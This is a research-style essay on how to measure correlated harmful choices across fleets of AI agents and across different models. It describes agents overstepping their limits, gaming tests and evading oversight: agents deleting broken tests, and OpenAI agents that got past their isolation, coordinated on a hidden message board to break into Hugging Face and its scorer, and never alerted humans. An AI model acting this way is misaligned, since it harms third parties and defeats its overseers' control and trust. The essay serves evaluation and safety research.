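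Measuring ρ therefore takes many more scenarios when harmful choices are rare. With five runs per scenario, a correlation of 0.5 and the same beta model, measuring it to within ±0.1 takes about 300 scenarios if p is 10% and about 2,900 if p is 1%.

These numbers hold only if the scenarios are independent, but evaluators often write many from one template. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts that share a template and have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, even if each prompt is run only once. When scenarios share templates, the evaluator should resample whole templates, with all their scenarios and runs.

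### Forecasting rare decisions

When harmful choices are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, an evaluator can try to extrapolate from scenarios where the model comes closest to making them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used way of doing this. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question, which is the same quantity as pₛ with a query in place of a scenario. Researchers can often calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, so it can be informative even if no sampled response is harmful.

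Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A deployment with n queries will probably include one at about that level, so Q(n) is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the deployment. An evaluation with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) directly, but Q(100,000) requires extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q to a score, −log(−log q). *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score declines linearly at high scores. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

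For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. These are probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A behaviour that was very unlikely in the evaluation could then occur about once in 60 attempts with the worst of 100,000 deployment queries.

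Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results from up to 90,000 other queries. They also measured *misaligned actions*, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions under up to 100,000 different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions). The alternative method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

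| Forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specified harmful answer | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, harmful information | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful answer in the whole deployment | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned action the likelier choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

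The factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. With 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average absolute error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 for the questions where a forecast is most useful, which are those where no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

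The tests of misaligned actions are the closest to harmful choices under pressure, but they used short, artificial multiple-choice questions. When an agent makes dozens of tool calls, no single word's probability gives pₛ, so the evaluator has to estimate pₛ from repeated runs. Jones and colleagues estimated pₛ this way for harmful instructions, using 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts remained accurate, but that many long agent runs would be very expensive.

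Later tests had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated the risk for 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries and used it to reliably predict the worst query in the other 70%. But the set was 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. If the split was random, nearly every request would have paraphrases in both parts, so the prediction would have been tested on few new requests.

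Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. They attribute such errors to random noise, a tail that curves away from the straight line, and rare kinds of input that are missing from the evaluation. Missing inputs are the most serious problem for safety because they push the forecast down, and the ordinary inputs may not reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast.

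Even an accurate forecast of the worst queries doesn't show how many instances will receive the same query. If the worst query has an elicitation probability of 50%, it leads to an average of 0.5 harmful choices when one instance receives it and 500 when 1,000 instances do. Jones and colleagues' forecast of at least one harmful response assumes a single response to each of n queries drawn separately from the same distribution. To apply it to a fleet, an evaluator also needs to know how often instances face the same situation.

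### Scenarios are not a random draw from deployment

These calculations treat the tested scenarios as a random sample of the situations an agent will face, but evaluators usually write or select them. Kaur points out that a test with no harmful results puts no limit on the rate of harmful choices in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test scenarios and deployment situations. The model could make the harmful choice only in situations that are common in deployment and almost absent from the test. An unrepresentative set of scenarios distorts the estimates of both p and ρ, because both depend on the mix of scenarios. Even well-chosen scenarios can mislead if the model recognises them as tests.

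Real usage data can reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier OpenAI models, removed the last response, and had a new model write a replacement. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several releases, the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a form of cheating with a forecast rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

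If evaluators sampled several responses to each conversation, they could also estimate ρ for real usage. But the study's main forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and excluded Codex. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses precision when harmful behaviour is very rare. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for extreme situations.

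Some pressures that would reach a whole fleet at once, such as the announcement that a model will be retired, may not appear in past usage. The evaluator has to invent those scenarios, and no number of runs can show how well they match the real event. An evaluator with 1,000 scenarios about broken tests could measure p and ρ precisely for broken tests but still not know either value for agents that learn they are about to be shut down.

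## Finding out whether instances influence one another

The calculations so far assume that each instance runs alone, but instances in a live fleet may read one another's messages, files and code. Suppose 1,000 programming agents each meet a broken test on the same morning, and 900 delete it. The cause could be a shared disposition, with each agent having a 90% chance of deleting the test whatever the others did. It could be a shared condition, such as an instruction sent that morning that raised every agent's chance from 10% to 90%. Or it could be influence, with 100 agents deleting the test unprompted and 800 more following after they saw those deletions in the shared code. The log would contain 900 deletions in all three cases.

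The timing of the deletions can suggest influence but can't prove it, because a burst could mean either that agents copied the first deletion or that the new instruction reached them all at once. Comparing agents that saw a deletion with agents that did not is also unreliable, because an agent that searches through other agents' work may already be looking for a way around the test. To identify influence, the evaluator has to control what each agent sees of the others.

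### A test with three arms

The evaluator uses the same model, scenarios and temperature throughout, and assigns runs at random to one of three arms:

- Isolated: each instance runs alone and learns nothing about other instances.
- Invented peer choices: each instance runs alone, but the text it receives includes a record of what other instances supposedly chose. The evaluator varies the share of peers that made the harmful choice, for example 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
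- Communicating: instances work in groups, see one another's real choices and can exchange messages.

The isolated arm provides p and ρ, and any correlation in it comes from shared dispositions or shared conditions. In the arm with invented choices, instances that see ten peers choosing harmfully and instances that see none differ only in the record they are shown, so the record must have caused any systematic difference in their behaviour. To make the record realistic, the evaluator can assemble it from real isolated runs, picking harmful and harmless ones in the required proportion. The communicating arm adds what a fixed record leaves out, such as arguments, requests, shared discoveries, and the effect of each changed decision on the next.

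| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Different scenarios within the isolated arm | Correlation without influence |
| Different shares of harmful peers within the invented-choices arm | The effect of seeing what peers chose |
| Average rate in the communicating and isolated arms | Whether contact makes harmful choices more or less common |
| Different groups in the same scenario within the communicating arm | Whether contact makes the members of a group move together |
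| Real groups and a simulation based on the invented-choices arm | The effect of arguments, requests and shared discoveries |

A test for influence has to compare how much the number of harmful choices varies between groups, as well as the average rate. Suppose the steady model, with its 10% chance of a harmful choice, runs in 20 groups of 50 on one scenario. If the instances are isolated, about five in each group make the harmful choice, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Now suppose that when the instances can communicate, all 50 make the harmful choice in two groups and none do in the other 18. The average is 10% in both cases, but communication has made all the instances within each group choose the same way.

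The evaluator can measure this change with the earlier formulas for MSB and MSW, using groups in place of scenarios. The resulting correlation is 1 for the communicating groups and close to 0 for isolated runs sorted into groups at random. Because every group faced the same scenario, this correlation comes from influence alone, and the evaluator should report it separately from ρ. The 1,000 communicating instances provide only 20 independent results, one per group, so the evaluator needs many groups.

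A record of peers' choices also shows an instance that other agents exist, and it may show that a forbidden action is possible or how to carry it out. One control is a record of peers' choices on an unrelated matter, such as which file they opened first. Another is to give isolated instances the same practical information in an ordinary document that doesn't mention peers. If they make the harmful choice as often as instances that saw the original record, the effect comes from the information rather than the peers' example. The evaluator should also check whether the record makes instances more likely to recognise the test.

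### How strongly models follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured influence in a task with nothing at stake. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent held one of two meaningless opinions, labelled k and z, and half the group started with each. At every step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the instructions did not ask them to agree.

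The researchers tested ten models: Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They swapped the two labels at random between steps to cancel any preference for one letter. Isolated agents would therefore split about evenly, so this task hardly needs an isolated arm. Fifty isolated agents would all agree by chance about once in 560 trillion attempts, but groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, in which each agent chose about ten times. Groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement, and those running Llama 3 70B moved towards it but did not reach it in the time allowed.

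Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability that an agent picks the first opinion approximately follows:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The single parameter β, called the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent picks each opinion half the time. If β is 1.5 and 60% of the group supports the first opinion, the next agent picks it 65% of the time. The majority therefore tends to grow until it settles at about 93%. If β is below 1, the group drifts back towards an even split. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

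To get from a large majority to unanimity, the group needs a favourable run of chance. This happens quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group size, so larger groups need a stronger majority force. But in most models the measured force became weaker as groups grew. The size at which it falls below the required level is the model's limit:

| Model | Largest group likely to reach unanimity |
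|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest size tested |

For comparison, the researchers estimated the limit for informal human groups at about 200. More capable models generally had higher limits. Agents in groups larger than the limit still influence one another. According to the formula, a group of 30 Llama agents would settle with about 96% on one side. A fleet in which 96% of instances make the harmful choice is hardly safer than one in which all do.

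An inability to count did not fully explain a weak majority force. De Marzo and colleagues also asked the models which letter was more common in a list of 501, where each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, although only GPT-4 Turbo reliably followed the majority in the main task. An evaluator who finds no influence in the invented-choices arm should run a similar check to make sure the instances understood the record.

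In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula, and two of five ways of wording the request gave Llama 3 70B a curve of a different shape, although De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model obeyed the same law (*1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo describes the set-up as deliberately minimal, with no memory, stakes or correct answer. He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but this experiment did not test that. He also warns against treating the result as evidence that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks.

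### From meaningless labels to harmful choices

A harmful choice is not a meaningless label, since most models have some preference against it. When De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no" as labels, the agents preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not cancel the effect, and the formula no longer fitted. One way to represent such a preference is to add a constant h to the formula:

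P(m) = ½[tanh(βm + h) + 1]

Here m is the share of peers that made the harmful choice minus the share that did not. Suppose an instance makes the harmful choice 10% of the time when it is isolated and also when its peers are evenly divided, which gives an h of −1.1. If β is 3, the invented-choices arm would produce these results:

| Share of peers that made the harmful choice | Chance that the instance makes it |
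|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 69% |
| 100% | 98% |

In a communicating group that starts with few harmful choices, the rate of harmful choices falls far below 10%. But if more than about 80% of the visible choices are harmful, the rate rises to about 97% and tends to stay there. An evaluator who ran only a few groups might miss this rise and conclude that contact makes the model safer. In a real fleet, it could happen by chance when only a handful of choices are visible, or because an attacker posted the first ones. The invented-choices arm reveals the danger because it includes high shares of harmful peer choices, which rarely arise on their own.

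Some evidence suggests that models can tip in this way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a preprint by De Marzo and four colleagues, tested nine models and found that their choices depended on both conformity and a built-in preference. According to Dolan, the test used 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled for a long time on a position that their members did not favour individually. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could flip a group's position, and the group kept its new position after the researchers removed them. The agents in this study only stated opinions, so the result doesn't show that agents would break a rule for the same reason.

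Dolan also describes a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that in effect compares the first two arms. Models that judged simple images correctly every time when alone began to give wrong answers when they read that a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than if it consisted of "kids" or "chatbots". An evaluator should therefore describe the invented peers as a deployed instance would see them. If the fleet's agents know that they are copies of one model, the record should include that fact.

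Group size matters too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint and colleagues studied groups of agents that had to settle on one of two words. Larger groups favoured the same word more consistently, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose that word. The size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the pair of words. This is compatible with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that large groups struggle to become unanimous, since a group can take longer to agree and still be more predictable in what it agrees on. Results from a communicating arm with groups of ten may therefore poorly predict how a fleet of 1,000 behaves, so the evaluator should test several sizes.

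### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

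| Agents | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | At most a few per cent |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board in the period examined | 533 | Over 90% |

About 700 agents joined in total. According to a footnote, the 533 had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some agents in the last row may have taken part only briefly. Based on the totals, at most about a third of the other board users joined, though some of those users had stopped running before the attack.

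These figures can't give a valid estimate of the correlation ρ. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, 700 would be 3.5% of them. Treating 90% as the chance that a second agent joins once the first has joined, the formula for the next instance would then give a ρ of 0.90. But the 90% describes agents that had already spent hours on the board together, not the chance that an isolated copy would join after another isolated copy had done so in the same scenario. The incident is also a single event, and ρ depends on how much the rate of harmful choices varies between scenarios.

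Many of the agents also had a particular reason to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that found the board usually had one of these tasks. These agents were under the same pressure before they read any messages. Agents with solvable tasks might have behaved differently even if they had read the same board.

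The agents that used the board had in effect selected themselves. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The messages may have helped such agents justify what they were already doing. The 90% joining rate could therefore reflect a minority of agents that were unusually willing to join.

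Once on the board, the agents did not decide independently, because they shared discoveries, asked one another for help and handed out work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with a single coordinating agent. The share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked. Imitation could explain this rise, but so could hundreds of agents with the same aim each responding to the same useful news.

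There is no comparison group of isolated agents to separate these explanations. The agents that never found the board cannot serve as one, because they more often had solvable tasks and lacked the access that board users shared. The investigation also covered only agents that used the board. The participants were not all copies of one model, since about 95% were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

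Evaluators could run the missing experiment in a closed simulation, with a stand-in for Hugging Face. Isolated instances would receive an impossible task and find the same means of access in an ordinary document. A second group would see an invented board on which 0%, 50% or 100% of their peers had joined the attack. A third group would share a working board. If the isolated instances attacked almost as often as those sharing a board, the main causes would be the impossible task and the opportunity. If the isolated instances rarely attacked, the main cause would be influence.

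### Why the agents joined and whether any held back

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. They found that 97 wanted access to ExploitGym's scorer or information about it. The scorer was the program that would decide whether they had passed. They also found that 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted access to shared systems or credentials more generally, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour.

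A shared aim seems to explain these numbers better than influence does, but they are weak evidence. An agent can respond to its peers without mentioning them in its reasoning, and the aim may have come from the board. One agent gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying.

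More direct evidence of influence comes from transcripts in which agents were reluctant to give up their own chance of passing but agreed after peers messaged them. Some experiments on the board were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its task but would give the others useful information. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated because it would lose its own chance, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead. Another tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, but apparently decided to go through with it after a peer pressed it to keep its word. These are selected examples, so they show that influence occurred but not how often.

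Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued with the rest of the attack. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

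Restraint also spread in at least one case. An agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. The communicating arm would show whether objections spread as easily as encouragement if the evaluator records refusals and objections as well as harmful choices.

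The agents may share a readiness to follow their peers. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent played an important role in making them defer to others. If so, closing one message board would leave the tendency in place, and a developer would also have to change the training.

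### Spread between agents and spread from the environment

Anderson distinguishes two ways many instances can suddenly go wrong together. In *agent-to-agent spread*, ideas or behaviour pass from one agent to another. In *environment-to-agent spread*, something in shared surroundings, such as a website or a company's code repository, leads many agents to misbehave without contact between them. Neither requires agents like those in Hubinger's scenario, which have a hidden long-term aim and wait for a signal to act on it.

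The incident probably involved both. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. The agents got this idea from the published paper on ExploitGym, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Many agents thus took the same mistaken belief from one paper, which helps explain why nearly all of the 100 joiners wanted information about the scorer. The agents could then use the board to act on that belief together. Anderson writes that it is not yet clear how strongly ideas spread between agents. He cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this kind of spread easy to mitigate at present, but suggests that researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real swarm.

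The isolated arm can detect environment-to-agent spread only if the test environment contains the feature that causes it. An evaluator who suspects a particular document or tool should therefore run isolated instances both with and without it. Agent-to-agent spread appears only in the other two arms. A message board combines the two pathways, because an agent can leave a note there for others to read after that agent has stopped running. Blocking direct messages between instances would not prevent this.

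The incident also shows that an evaluator can't assume instances are isolated from one another. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that was not meant for messages. Anderson reports that OpenAI had erased an earlier message board without noticing it, and that the agents later set up another. He also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs.

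To keep runs in the isolated arm from influencing one another, the evaluator should give each run its own storage, accounts and package store. The evaluator can also place a different random string in each run's files and search the other runs' transcripts for it. A match would show that information had leaked between runs, but finding no matches would not prove that none had. If the evaluator misses a leak, the estimate of ρ may include the effect of influence between runs, and the confidence interval may be too narrow because the scenarios are no longer independent.

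## Comparing different models and allowing for shared difficulty

A developer can run part of a fleet on a second model, so that a flaw in one model does not affect every instance. Suppose 500 of 1,000 instances run on model A and 500 on model B, and each model always makes the harmful choice in one scenario out of ten and never in the others. If the same scenarios are dangerous for both models, all 1,000 instances make the harmful choice in one scenario out of ten. If the two models' dangerous scenarios are unrelated, all 1,000 make it in one scenario out of 100, and exactly 500 make it in 18 out of 100. The average is 100 harmful choices per scenario in both cases.

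Let aₛ and bₛ be the probabilities that an instance of A and an instance of B make the harmful choice in scenario s, and let p_A and p_B be their averages. The correlation between the choices of one instance of each model is:

between-model correlation = Cov(aₛ, bₛ) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

If A and B are the same model, this is ρ. In a large fleet split evenly between two models, about half of all pairs of instances run on the same model. If each model has a ρ of 0.8 and the between-model correlation is 0.6, the average correlation in the fleet is 0.7. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on how far the between-model correlation falls below ρ. Most published evidence on this comes from wrong answers and faulty programs.

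### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions). On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average across pairs of models, which is the figure Gradient Institute cites. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

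Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement depends on the characteristics of the two models. Their coefficients imply these rates of agreement when both models are wrong:

| Pair of models | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same developer, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same developer and architecture, average accuracy | Architecture not included | 54% |
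| Different developers, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 74% | 45% |

Accuracy mattered much more than the developer on Helm, but on HuggingFace it mattered less than sharing a developer and an architecture. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

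Accurate models may agree on errors because they have become more alike, or because the questions they still miss are mostly hard ones, which often have one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are also counted as making the same mistake.

The 60% figure has no useful equivalent for a yes-or-no harmful choice. If the only harmful option is to delete the broken test, two agents that both choose it always match. The evaluator needs to know how often both agents delete the test, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

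### CAPA, a measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. It uses the probability that each model assigns to every option of a multiple-choice question. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

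observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

The sum runs over the options o. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and k the number of options in a question:

chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

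A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would. Positive values mean more agreement, and negative values mean less. If an evaluator has only the models' chosen answers, each chosen option counts as probability 1 and the others as 0.

When an evaluator applies the formula to two options and treats the safe choice as correct, CAPA equals the between-model correlation if both models have the same harmful-choice rate. For example, suppose A and B each have a 10% chance of making the harmful choice in one half of the scenarios and a 90% chance in the other half. They agree 82% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, so CAPA is 0.64.

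Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. It rose only slightly on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not an important reason for this trend. Difficulty could still be one reason CAPA is above zero.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct solutions, and each gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second model that approves a fleet's actions could therefore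 be too lenient if it resembles the models in the fleet.

### What remains after adjusting for difficulty

Zinner's working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using existing results for 395 models on 27,842 questions, Zinner found a median CAPA of 0.498. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018.

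The adjustment uses *item response theory*, which examiners developed to compare students and test questions. It predicts the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^(−d(ability − difficulty))]

Each model has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination d, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Software estimates these from the full table of right and wrong answers. The *residual* is the actual result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the predicted chance of success. If two models each had a 20% chance on a hard question and both miss it, their residuals are only −0.2. If each had a 95% chance and both miss, their residuals are −0.95, which is much stronger evidence of a shared weakness. The residual correlation is the correlation between two models' residuals across questions.

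Zinner's two medians are different statistics, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the effect of the adjustment. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by fitting two item response models, one that treats all questions as equally difficult and one that lets difficulty vary. On the Helm and HuggingFace data, correlations were much lower under the second model, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

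However, the adjustment can also remove real dependence, because it estimates difficulty from the same models that it compares. With only two models, it could attribute every shared failure to the difficulty of the question. If only one family of models is tested, a question that is hard only for that family looks hard in general. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them looked like noise, but correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as models from other developers were added. They found the same pattern with income predictions from 40 *random forests*, a simpler kind of machine-learning model. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can fully account for any pattern of agreement.

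A near-zero residual correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the models are diverse and the adjustment is reasonable. Zinner's large sample of models helps, but only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs shared enough questions to compare. In a further test, ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions. The remaining dependence between model families was 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093), which is small but probably not zero.

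Zinner found almost no relation between which models failed together and who developed them. Jo and colleagues, however, found two clusters in the HuggingFace data that seemed to follow shared contributors, model families or development methods. They concluded that those models share some weaknesses that general difficulty doesn't explain, but that the Helm data were inconclusive.

### When to adjust

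Whether to adjust for shared difficulty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate how many agents will fail together in a hard situation, the evaluator should not adjust, because the shared difficulty is part of the risk being estimated. In the example with a CAPA of 0.64, A and B each have a 90% chance of making the harmful choice in half the scenarios. In each of those scenarios, 1,000 instances will make about 900 harmful choices, whether they all run on A or half of them run on B. After an adjustment for the scenario, the correlation is 0, because the instances choose independently once the scenario is known. An evaluator who relied on that 0 would expect about 500 harmful choices in every scenario.

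The mistake would be worse for copies of one model. A full adjustment gives a correlation of 0 for both the all-or-nothing model and the steady one, so it removes what ρ measures.

Adjusting for shared difficulty helps when the evaluator wants to know whether a second model adds independent judgement. If the residual correlation between A and B is clearly positive, the two models share a weakness that other models of similar ability lack, and a different second model may do better. If it is near zero in a diverse group of models, replacing B with a similar model will probably not help much. The developer would do better to change the situation, for instance by giving agents a way to report a broken test.

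A second model may be a poor safeguard even if its residual correlation with the first is zero. In the example, B's decisions are independent of A's within each scenario, but if B approves whatever it would have done itself, it lets through 82% of A's harmful actions. The unadjusted figures measure how much harm gets through.

In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of the excluded applicants too, because they were unsuited to the job. That matters for judging whether the models share a bias, but it doesn't change the number of people without an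 interview.

Zinner also tested conditions that many agents could meet at once. A severe conflict between instructions raised the rate of joint failure 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Giving models the same wrong evidence had a modest effect in an older group of models and no clear effect in a newer one. Zinner presents the instruction conflict as proof that a shared condition can make models fail together, but doesn't claim that this is common in deployment. The conflict test is closer to a pressure scenario than an exam question is, but it measured whether models failed at a task, not whether they chose to do harm.

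### Independent programs with the same faults

Software engineers faced shared difficulty long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. This makes software much more reliable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programs written by students at two universities in a 1984 experiment. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment.

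Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

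Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of why software versions fail together, based on how prone programmers are to introduce shared faults. If a share pₛ of all possible versions would fail on input s, and p is the average of pₛ across inputs, two versions picked at random both fail with probability p² + Var(pₛ). The same formula gives the chance that two copies of an AI model both make the harmful choice. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to versions developed by different methods, and showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. For two versions developed by different methods, the covariance between the methods' failure rates replaces the variance, and the same is true for two different AI models.

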